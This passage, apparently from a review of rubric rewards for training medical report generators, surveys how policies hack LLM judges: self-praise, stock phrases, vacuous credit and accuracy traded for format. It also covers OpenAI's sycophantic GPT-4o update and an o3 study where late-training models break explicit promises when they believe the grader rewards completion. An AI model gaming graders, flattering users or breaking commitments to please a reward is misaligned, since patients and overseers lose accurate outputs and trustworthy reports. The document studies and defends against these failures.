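Once a habit appeared, how fast it spread depended more on how hard it was to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the model directly for each feature, it produced three of them at least 95 per cent of the time and the three-part format 66 per cent of the time. The three-part format spread slowly, while the other features became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps.

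In the two runs without hacking, the policy may have produced the features too rarely to learn to exploit them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on judges that check mathematics answers. The researchers multiplied how often the starting policy produced each type of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. The type with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 main runs with exploitation, while the type with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only six. The policy almost never wrote such answers naturally, so the researchers had added them to its fine-tuning data. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an undeserved reward is often the only one in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage.

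Testing the judge alone is therefore not enough for a report generator. An odd phrase that the judge overrates may never matter if the policy never writes it, but a slightly higher score for a stock sentence that already ends half the reports could change the policy within a few dozen training steps.

The damage in CHERRL varied with the feature. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score reached 43.2 with the friendly closing and 44.4 with the favoured words, but fell to 36.1 with self-praise. A bonus of 0.5 is large, at half the range of the rubric score, so natural biases may take longer to show.

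### Finding the onset from training logs

CHERRL can also test detectors because it records when each feature became common. Wang and colleagues built an agent that has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards from a run, but not the separate rubric score or the planted bias. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut might be, counts how often it appears at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread.

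The best version detected all six cases, with a total error of 120 steps, 82 of them in the run where the format spread gradually. General coding agents based on Claude models also detected all six, but with total errors of 269 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing them across steps, missed three of the six, and giving it the rewards as well did not help.

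The agent sometimes identified when the hacking started but got the cause wrong. One version placed the start of self-praise on HealthBench one step early but described it as a formatting template. The test also covered only the six runs with hacking, not the two without, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Planted phrases are also easier to detect by counting patterns than a gradual shift from precise follow-up instructions to vaguer ones would be.

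### Models in place of human readers

All the main results above rely on using one model to identify another's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. The panel members' macro-F1 scores were between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports treating the panel as the better marker. But the strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, within the panel members' range, so these figures give little reason to trust the panel over the strong judge when it rejects a criterion that the judge credits. The exploitation rates of 15 to 28 per cent in the strong-judge runs may therefore consist partly of ordinary disagreement between equally good markers. The evidence for the rise under the weak judge is stronger, because it includes the decline on HealthBench.

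Three models that agree may also share a mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges are worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. With φ at 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and a panel of three would be worth 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never be unanimously wrong. The task was simpler than marking a medical answer, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that two quite different kinds of rubric judge tend to err on the same items.

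Training can teach a policy to exploit mistakes that several judges share. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies that scored highly with a stronger reference judge and with the judge of a separate benchmark without giving good answers. A falling score from a panel of judges is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a stable score is of quality.

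Even where graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another, an individual judge can be consistently too strict or too lenient. *MAM-AI* (2026) compared five judges with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench verdicts and found that GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did, while the largest open models were too lenient. A judge can also agree well overall but be unreliable on some criteria, so *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking judges against physicians separately for each criterion. For the rubrics here, that would mean testing whether the panel is as reliable on "contains no incorrect statements" as on "mentions a follow-up X-ray".

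A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans do the rating. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that one judge's scores for the news summaries in SummEval correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with experts' ratings but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers' ratings, even though each group's average ratings were reliable.

Direct human checks of trained policies were small. In CHERRL, two of the researchers re-marked answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the rubric judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mahmoud and colleagues used expert labels for answers by older GPT-4 models, not answers by their own policies late in training, when a judge's errors matter most. They also did not ask clinicians to compare the untrained and trained policies, so it is unknown whether clinicians would share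 the panel's preference for the shorter, less complete answers.

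## Controlled tests of remedies

Each remedy below mainly targets one of four faults. The first two are a judge that gives undeserved credit and a rubric that leaves out a quality the output should have. A stronger judge gives less undeserved credit but cannot reward a quality missing from the rubric, and adding criteria does not help if the judge credits them wrongly. The other two faults appear as training proceeds. A criterion that every output already meets stops influencing the update, and a sum of several rewards can rise while the most important one falls.

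### Finding missing criteria before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. One language model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect. The judge model confirms that the answer earns full marks, and a second judge confirms that the defect makes it much worse. Another model then revises the rubric. They keep the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer model approves the new wording. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

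In one example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the continent. Similarly, a discharge summary written to exploit the rubric for the pneumonia patient might meet every criterion but include an invented allergy.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics ranked 77.1 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 70.1 per cent for the unrepaired ones. When the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out a flawed answer, accuracy was 71.7 per cent. Longer rubrics do not explain the gain, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

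*Rubric Armor* then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 chatbot requests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9 per cent before training, 30.2 after training on unrepaired rubrics and 33.6 after training on repaired ones. The paper calls such length-adjusted gains indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The repairs cover only defects that the attacking model produces and the second judge recognises, and a policy may find others over hundreds of training steps.

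Gaps that affect the ranking of the best outputs do the most harm, according to a theorem by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*. They assume that the true rewards of the starting model's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy changes the order of the outputs but not the spread. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the ideal policy again weights an output with proxy reward u by e^(u/β). If t(u) is the true reward of that output, then:

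average true reward = ∫ t(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals from 0 to 1

At β = 0.1, the 10 per cent of outputs with the highest proxy rewards make up 63 per cent of what the policy generates, and the bottom half make up less than 1 per cent. A perfect proxy gives an average true reward of 0.90. Reversing the proxy's ranking of the bottom half leaves the average at 0.90, but reversing its ranking of the top half lowers it to 0.60. The KL divergence is 1.3 in all three cases, so it can't be used to detect the drop in true reward.

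To improve the ranking of the best answers, the method scores a pool of answers with the current rubric and shows the top two to a language model, which adds or refines criteria to separate them. In a medical example, two strong answers tied until the model added a criterion that the answer should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The table shows results after GRPO training on medical questions. The win rates are against a stronger version of the same 8-billion-parameter model.

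| Rubric used in training | Win rate (%) | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 21.7 | 0.300 |
| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 22.4 | 0.291 |
| Refined on one pair from a stronger model | 26.5 | 0.316 |
| Refined on four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4 | 0.335 |
| Refined on four pairs from several strong models | 34.4 | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the HealthBench gain, which was measured on physicians' criteria, is better evidence. Over-optimisation still appeared in longer runs, but it began later. The refined rubrics also remained poor at comparing good answers, the task the theorem singles out. On pairs of good answers, the last rubric in the table agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 47.9 per cent of the time, up from 40.3 per cent for the first, with ties counted as errors. On pairs of weaker answers,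 the last rubric agreed 69.8 per cent of the time.

### Adding criteria during training

Some bad habits, such as self-praise, appear only during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore updates the rubric at every step. For each prompt, the researchers pair eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control model, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. A language model lists the differences within each pair and turns the important ones into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the researchers add about eight criteria to the human-written rubric and then calculate the rewards.

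They also derive a limit on the harm from missing criteria. If the judge marks every criterion correctly, the gap between the ideal update and the actual one is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. If a rubric lacks two criteria with weights of 3 and 2, adding the first lowers this limit by 60 per cent. The limit falls only if readers want what the new criterion describes, and a mistaken criterion adds an error of its own.

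Changing the rubric during training improved results by up to 8 per cent over a comparison run that used the human-written rubrics without additions. The benchmarks included AlpacaEval and held-out questions with fixed human-written rubrics. The gain suggests that even careful rubric writers miss criteria that become visible in a policy's outputs.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to long research reports. Its 8-billion-parameter model searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a report with citations. Before training, a language model writes initial criteria, after reading search results for most of the questions. The search results let the rubric include facts that this language model may not know, and the initial criteria apply throughout training. During training, the same language model reads all the reports in a group and adds positive criteria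 for strengths or newly found information, and negative criteria for faults such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve citation scores. Sentence-level credit also discourages such copying.

To limit the cost, the method discards any added criterion on which all the reports score the same and, of the rest, keeps those whose scores have the largest standard deviations. A criterion met by four of eight reports has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.33 for one met by seven. The method can therefore rank a criterion about layout above one that catches a dangerous error in a single report.

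| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific literature reports | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| Research questions in many fields | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| General research reports | 39.0 | 45.4 |

These are large gains on tasks close to report generation. But the second stage also included rewards for format, searching and citations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the rubric.

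### Replacing stale criteria

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison directly in *RARE*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts and changed only the criteria on which all eight scripts in a group earned full marks. A language model replaced up to three of these criteria at a time with new ones based on the remaining differences between the scripts, and the judge scored the same scripts again before the training update.

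In one group, every script included the requested elements, among them a ghost. The replacement criterion tested whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script got no marks because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

GPT-5.4 scored scripts for 596 new requests on 12 fixed measures. The results are averages over four training runs.

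| Training | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| *DR Tulu*'s rubric method, adapted | 70.4 |
| *RARE*, new criteria describe desired qualities | 74.0 |
| *RARE*, both kinds of new criteria | 74.6 |
| *RARE*, new criteria describe observed flaws | 75.8 |

Changing criteria does not always improve results, since the adapted *DR Tulu* method did worse than a fixed rubric. The test may have disadvantaged that method, because fictional scripts give little scope for criteria based on retrieved facts. New criteria about flaws became stale less often than the other kinds, but 24.5 per cent of the flaw criteria that the researchers tracked were later met by all eight scripts.

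Once a criterion is replaced, the reward no longer preserves the behaviour it required. Tian and colleagues checked whether the behaviour lasted by scoring new scripts on the replaced criteria. At the end of training, 90.4 per cent of scripts still earned full marks on them. Some of the failures may not reflect a decline, because a policy that meets a criterion only 95 per cent of the time will still produce eight successes in a row about two thirds of the time. For a discharge summary, though, a designer would want to exempt a criterion such as "does not recommend ibuprofen" from replacement.

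### Guarding against judge errors

Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges sometimes credit content that an answer never states. Fan and Yoon (2026) call this vacuous credit in *MetaRubric*. In their example, a criterion requires the model to ask where a patient lives, and the judge accepts an answer that says only that guidelines vary by region.

In one test, GPT-5.5 removed everything that a particular criterion required from each of 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0 per cent of these criteria, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 removed generic statements instead, the two judges still gave credit for 93.1 and 95.0 per cent, respectively. Removing the required content did affect the verdicts, but much less than it should have.

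Their remedy is to have the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present (coverage), and whether the evidence supports that content. The lowest score counts:

- credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)
- rubric reward = min(weighted credit, support for the whole answer) × (1 + quality) ÷ 2

Suppose a summary names an antibiotic but not its dose, and the judge gives 0.9 for satisfaction, 0.2 for coverage and 0.8 for support. The credit is the lowest of the three scores, 0.2, whereas their average would be 0.63. The second formula also limits the reward when an answer earns its credits but makes unsupported claims elsewhere. Quality is the lowest of the scores for relevance, coherence and concision.

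The full method also revises criteria and weights, trains on altered copies of each prompt, and rewards answers that enable a small model to answer factual questions. On the accuracy part of difficult HealthBench questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 10.3 with the full method, 9.7 with Dr. GRPO and 7.2 with ordinary GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.0 with the full method and 13.3 with Dr. GRPO. Removing the coverage and support checks from the smaller model's training lowered its score by 1.2 points, but each version was trained only once. The checks probably help, but the same judge gives all three scores, and a judge that credits an answer with content it lacks may overrate its coverage too.

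*Rubric Dropout* makes the judge's mistakes harder to exploit without changing the judge. At each training step, the method ignores a random 30 or 50 per cent of a prompt's criteria, so a shortcut that satisfies one overrated criterion earns a reward only some of the time. All the outputs in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable.

For example, suppose one output leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50 per cent chance of being ignored, both outputs lead by 2 points on average. The reward for broad improvement is steadier, because its lead has a standard deviation of 1, while the single-criterion lead is always either 0 or 4 and has a standard deviation of 2.

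Without dropout, the gap between the training judge's score and Claude's score on difficult HealthBench questions grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model at their peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria ignored | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
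| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from it, but it did reduce the later decline. In science, the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Ignoring half the criteria also cut the average late gap between the two judges in science from 37.2 to 29.5 points.

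The medical gains are also uncertain. With a 4-billion-parameter model, ignoring half the criteria raised the late score from 23.2 to 26.2 in one run, but a second run reached only 23.1. Another variant ignores similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-duplicate cannot keep rewarding the same shortcut. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, but in the setting with the largest difference, ordinary dropout scored higher in the earlier pair of runs.

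Giving more weight to the criteria on which the judge's verdicts varied most within a group was worse than no intervention, with a late medical score of 27.0. This result is a reason for caution about ranking criteria by standard deviation, as *DR Tulu* does, although *DR Tulu* also writes new criteria.

Randomly omitting criteria can let serious errors go unpenalised. In the earlier example, discharge Summary A omitted the X-ray and Summary B recommended ibuprofen. Whenever a draw drops the ibuprofen criterion but keeps the X-ray criterion, GRPO reinforces Summary B, the harmful one. *Rubric Dropout* suggests never dropping certain criteria but does not test this.

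### When one reward dominates the sum

All these methods add scores together at some point. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show that the total can be misleading even when every component is valid. They trained a model on mathematics problems with equal weights for accuracy, format and length control. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

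Under these weights, a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted scores 1, while a short, well-formatted, wrong answer scores 2. Format and length are easier to learn than accuracy, so the policy soon writes mostly short, wrong answers. Correct answers then become so rare that many groups contain none, so accuracy doesn't affect the update in those groups.

One remedy, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them. This stops a reward with a wide spread from dominating the sum, but it can also magnify noise. Suppose a group has two summaries, and the first scores 0.40 higher on completeness and 0.02 lower on accuracy. With a plain sum, the first summary gets the higher total. With separate normalisation, the two gaps become the same size and cancel out, even if the accuracy gap is only noise in the checker.

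Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training. A reward gets more weight if its average is lower than the others', if it varies a lot or if it has stopped improving. If accuracy averaged 0.10 and format and length each averaged 0.95, the first criterion alone would give accuracy a weight of 2.61 and the other two 0.20 each. The correct but untidy answer would then score 2.61 and the tidy wrong one 0.39.

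| Training on mathematics | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.9 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 |
| Fixed weights, accuracy counts double | 45.9 |
| Equal weights, each reward normalised first | 52.5 |
| Adjusted weights | 60.7 |

Only the run with adjusted weights beat the untrained model. Its answers followed the format less often than those from the run with equal weights (70 against 94 per cent), but most users would accept that trade-off.

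The same fault appeared in long answers with citations. On questions that call for a plain explanation, training Llama-3.1-8B with equal weights for correctness and citation quality raised the citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. With adjusted weights, the citation score was 77.0 and correctness was 65.3. Adjusting the weights helped a Qwen model much less, raising correctness from 18.0 with equal weights to 23.5.

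### Gates for serious errors

Adjusted weights suit qualities that a designer wants to balance, but they can reduce the weight on a safety requirement too early. Suppose a policy names the correct side of the chest in 98 per cent of reports and has an average layout score of 0.60. The signal for low averages would set the weights at 0.41 for the correct side and 1.59 for layout. Layout would then count nearly four times as much as the correct side, which a hospital would be unlikely to want while two reports in a hundred still name the wrong side.

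A gate that sets the reward to 0, like the one that Yu and colleagues used, removes this trade but teaches the policy nothing when every output in a group fails. A layered version avoids this problem. If r is the score on the other criteria, between 0 and 1, the reward could be:

- 0.5 + 0.5r for a safe output
- 0.5r for an unsafe one

Summary A meets criteria worth 11 of 15 points and would earn 0.87. Summary B meets every criterion but recommends ibuprofen, so it would earn 0.50. No unsafe summary can score higher than a safe one, and the better of two unsafe summaries still scores higher. However, a blank page would tie with Summary B. If most of a policy's attempts are unsafe, training with a gate can therefore lead it to write very little.

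There is little direct evidence for gates. The support limit in *MetaRubric* works partly like a gate, but the test that removed it also removed the checks on individual criteria, so it did not isolate the limit's effect. In the chest X-ray experiment, rewarding a description only when its box was in the right place worked better than training on either reward alone, unless the threshold was too strict. A gate also needs a reliable detector. The automatic scores that failed to track wrong locations in radiology reports could not be used to enforce a rule against naming the wrong side.

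### Who judged the results

| Remedy | Main fault it addresses | Who or what judged the main comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| *Rubric Armor* | Missing criteria | GPT-4.1 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | Missing distinctions between good outputs | GPT-4.1, and HealthBench's physician-written criteria |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Missing criteria | Gemini 2.5 Pro with human-written criteria, and public benchmarks |
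| *DR Tulu* | Missing and stale criteria | Benchmarks with human-written or human-checked criteria |
| *RARE* | Stale criteria | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and human readers |
| *MetaRubric* | Judge error | GPT-5.5, and known answers on one benchmark |
| *Rubric Dropout* | Judge error | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Aggregation | Known answers, automatic evaluators and a reward model |

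People wrote or checked many of the criteria in these tests, but models usually decided whether an output met them. *RARE* is the exception. It had five doctoral students in computer science compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which training had produced each one. Three of them rated every pair. By majority vote, the version trained with replacement criteria about flaws won 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric version won 13, with nine ties or split votes. If those nine count as half a win each, the preference is 70.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60.0 to 80.8. This is good evidence that readers noticed the improvement in fictional scripts, but it does not show that a policy trained this way would keep a radiology report accurate once the accuracy criteria could be replaced.

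## What clinicians and model developers report

Radiologists who can see the X-ray can find errors in a generated report even when the reference report contains the same errors, and can judge whether an error matters to the patient. Companies that train widely used models have also described how their rewards worked in practice. These accounts are less controlled than the experiments above, but they cover outcomes that automatic scores leave out.

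### A small lead among readers

To test UniRG-CXR, the chest X-ray model trained with the composite reward, Liu and colleagues recruited four board-certified radiologists, two from the United States and one each from Canada and India. The radiologists saw the current and previous X-rays, rated four models' reports on a scale of 1 to 5 and listed the errors. The last two columns show the number of clinically significant errors per report.

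| Model | Overall | Completeness | Factual accuracy | All errors | False statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 3.98 | 4.32 | 2.49 | 0.292 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.77 | 2.58 | 0.492 | 0.975 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.54 | 3.88 | 3.11 | 0.433 | 1.183 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.81 | 3.33 | 0.533 | 1.283 |

UniRG-CXR did best in every column, but it led GPT-5 by only 0.15 points overall and 0.09 errors per report. Its lead on automatic scores was much larger. On MIMIC-CXR, its 1/RadCliQ was 1.31 against 0.86 for GPT-5, and its BLEU score was 26.6 against 14.3.

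The automatic scores and the radiologists' ratings come from different X-rays, and a five-point rating can't be converted into RadCliQ, so rankings are easier to compare than margins. On two further datasets, GPT-5 had a lower 1/RadCliQ than MedVersa and MedGemma, yet the radiologists rated it above both overall. Reports score better on RadCliQ when their wording matches the references, which may explain part of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the radiologists also gave GPT-5 the lowest rating for factual accuracy.

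The overall rating does not show where UniRG-CXR did better than GPT-5. The model made 41 per cent fewer significant false statements but only 10 per cent fewer significant omissions. In one case it wrote "No pneumothorax" for a woman with a chest tube after surgery on her oesophagus, and a radiologist marked this as a significant error. A score based on a reference report would catch such a mistake only if the reference mentioned the pneumothorax.

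The sample was probably small. All eight averages in the last two columns match whole numbers divided by 120, which suggests 120 ratings per model, such as 30 reports read by four radiologists. If so, the radiologists counted 12 fewer omissions for UniRG-CXR than for GPT-5. Agreement between the radiologists, averaged over three kinds of correlation, was 0.54.

### Which errors readers find

Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, compared reports by Flamingo-CXR, a fine-tuned Google model, with radiologists' original reports. Sixteen radiologists assessed 554 cases from an American hospital and an Indian hospital group, with two radiologists per case. In over 60 per cent of cases from each country, at least one of the two preferred the AI report.

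That criterion is lenient. If each radiologist independently preferred the AI report 37 per cent of the time, at least one of two would prefer it in 60 per cent of cases. The result could therefore hold even if most individual verdicts went against the AI report.

Errors in the AI reports most often concerned the location of a finding or the finding itself, while those in the human reports most often concerned severity or the finding itself. None of the automatic scores tested on *RadEval* tracked location errors reliably, so a designer who relied on them could easily miss one of the model's most common errors.

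Readers can also estimate whether a fault would change a patient's care. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, experts compared MedGemma's reports with the originals. They rated MedGemma's report as equal or superior for 68 per cent of normal X-rays and 49 per cent of abnormal ones. But they expected 81 per cent of all its reports to lead to the same or better clinical decisions, so they judged some reports worse than the originals but unlikely to lead to worse decisions. These were predictions, as no clinician used the reports to treat patients.

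### Clear reports that miss the disease

In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three chest radiologists rated the original reports on 478 emergency patients in Seoul and reports by five models, without knowing the source of each. In the table, a report is acceptable if it needs at most minor revision. A serious miss is a clinically significant miss that the radiologist considered inexcusable.

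| Source | Acceptable (%) | Serious miss (%) | Clear language (%) | Median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 74.3 | 13.9 | 78.1 | 5 |
| AIRead | 84.5 | 5.3 | 82.9 | 10 |
| MedGemma | 71.4 | 16.8 | 69.7 | 275 |
| MAIRA-2 | 65.6 | 24.5 | 78.4 | 19 |
| MedVersa | 63.7 | 25.9 | 88.4 | 46 |
| Lingshu | 41.1 | 43.0 | 88.0 | 32 |

MedVersa and Lingshu had the clearest language but also made serious misses most often, so a judge that rewards fluent text could score the more dangerous reports higher. MedGemma had fewer serious misses, but its long lists of possibilities made its reports harder to use. One of the three readers consistently marked MedGemma down for its style, but Korean radiologists usually write very short reports, so readers elsewhere might mind less.

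There are three reasons to treat AIRead's results with some caution. At least one author is affiliated with Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. A national doctors' strike increased the radiologists' workload during part of the study. Lim and colleagues also note that some radiologists may have seen a CT scan before finalising their reports, which would have helped them.

Every patient had a CT scan on the same day, which gave the researchers a standard independent of any reading of the X-ray. The scans showed a pleural effusion in 202 patients, and the radiologists' reports mentioned it in 87 of them and AIRead's in 138. AIRead also reported an effusion in 22 of the 276 patients without one, and the radiologists did so in 7. Some of the missed effusions were probably too small to see on an X-ray.

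At least 51 of AIRead's correct mentions were missing from the original reports, so a reward that used the reports as references would have counted those mentions as false findings.

### Drafts in daily use

Most hospitals that adopt these models will have a radiologist edit the draft. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied this arrangement in live care at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals. The study compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written earlier without drafts.

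With drafts, average writing time fell from 189 to 160 seconds (15.5 per cent), while a control group of radiologists without drafts showed no change. Blinded reviewers found no difference in accuracy or writing quality across 800 reports. Radiologists later added corrections to 16 of the unassisted reports and 17 of the assisted ones. The radiologists chose when to use the drafts, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

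The edits show what a radiologist was unwilling to sign, which no score does. The changes amounted to 31 per cent of the draft's words for a typical chest X-ray and 63 per cent for other X-rays. But this count includes both factual corrections and changes of personal preference. The Northwestern model reduces the preference changes by taking the radiologist's name as an input, so it can adapt the draft to that person's habits.

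If a model were rewarded when radiologists make few edits to its reports, it would get full marks for an error that the radiologist overlooks, and a vague sentence that nobody corrects would score as well as a precise one.

The same study tested whether the drafts could be used to find urgent cases. A program searched draft reports on 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed immediate attention, leaving out small ones and patients who had just had chest surgery. Radiologists had telephoned the clinical team about 33 such cases, and the program flagged 24 of them. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain. Of the program's 78 flags, 56 were for real pneumothoraces.

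This test measured whether the report helped someone decide what to do next, which a comparison of finding labels does not. The alerts appeared about 24 seconds after the X-ray, while the radiologists' calls came after about 24 minutes. The researchers hid the alerts from clinicians, so they could not measure any benefit to patients.

Edited AI drafts are not always as good as reports written from scratch. Huang and colleagues note that in the later version of the Flamingo-CXR study, published in *Nature Medicine*, radiologists preferred human reports to edited AI reports on the American X-rays but not on the other dataset. They attribute such disagreement to both model errors and differences in clinical practice.

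### A randomised trial with junior radiologists

In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists in China to work with or without AI drafts. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist then revised the reports for clinical use. Five experienced radiologists rated the junior radiologists' reports.

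The assisted reports scored 4.36 out of 5 for quality and took 121 seconds to write, compared with 4.12 and 148 seconds for the unassisted reports. At least three of the five raters preferred the assisted report to the unassisted one in 54.3 per cent of cases, but preferred the unedited AI draft in only 30.4 per cent, so the radiologists' edits made a large difference.

The statistical tests treated the 296 patients as the sample, although the researchers had randomised radiologists. With only ten radiologists in each group, a few fast or careful ones could account for part of the difference.

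Radiologists with drafts also diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4 per cent of patients, compared with 36.1 per cent for those without, a difference of about 48 patients. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists more confidence, so that "possible bilateral bronchitis" became "bilateral bronchitis". Greater certainty makes a report clearer, but it helps the patient only if the diagnosis is right. The trial cannot show how many of the extra diagnoses were correct, because its reference standard was the hospitals' own published reports. A reward for clear, decisive wording could encourage the same shift without making diagnoses more accurate.

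The model in this trial had only supervised fine-tuning. These clinical studies show what readers value and where drafts fail, but they don't show which reward would help, because none of them compares a model before and after reinforcement learning.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of a reward in a released product involved chat rather than reports. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, and the new version became sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honest or useful advice. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

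According to OpenAI, the changes in this update together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 0.3 higher on user ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have a weight of 0.2, the flattering answer's combined reward is 0.10 lower. If both weights are 0.5, its combined reward is 0.05 higher, and training reinforces it.

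OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so it was a poor held-out measure. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block releases because of such qualitative warnings, even when the quantitative results looked good.

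A hospital could repeat the mistake by rewarding a model for drafts that its radiologists rate highly and then using the same ratings to approve the model. A radiologist at the end of a long shift may well prefer a draft that agrees with their first impression.

OpenAI openly describes its decisions but gives almost no measurements. It does not say what the primary signal was, how much weight the user ratings had or how much sycophancy increased. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part". Without a training run that omitted only the user ratings, outsiders cannot tell how much of the failure the ratings caused. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

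### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

A policy can exploit a reward without knowing how the reward works, as it may just repeat whatever scored well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for a more deliberate behaviour, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

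They trained two copies of the same version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task that the copies could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion (%) | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty (%) |
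|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before reading any documents, the late version already broke the promise about as often as the copy in the 87 per cent condition, so it usually behaved like a model that expects a reward for finishing.

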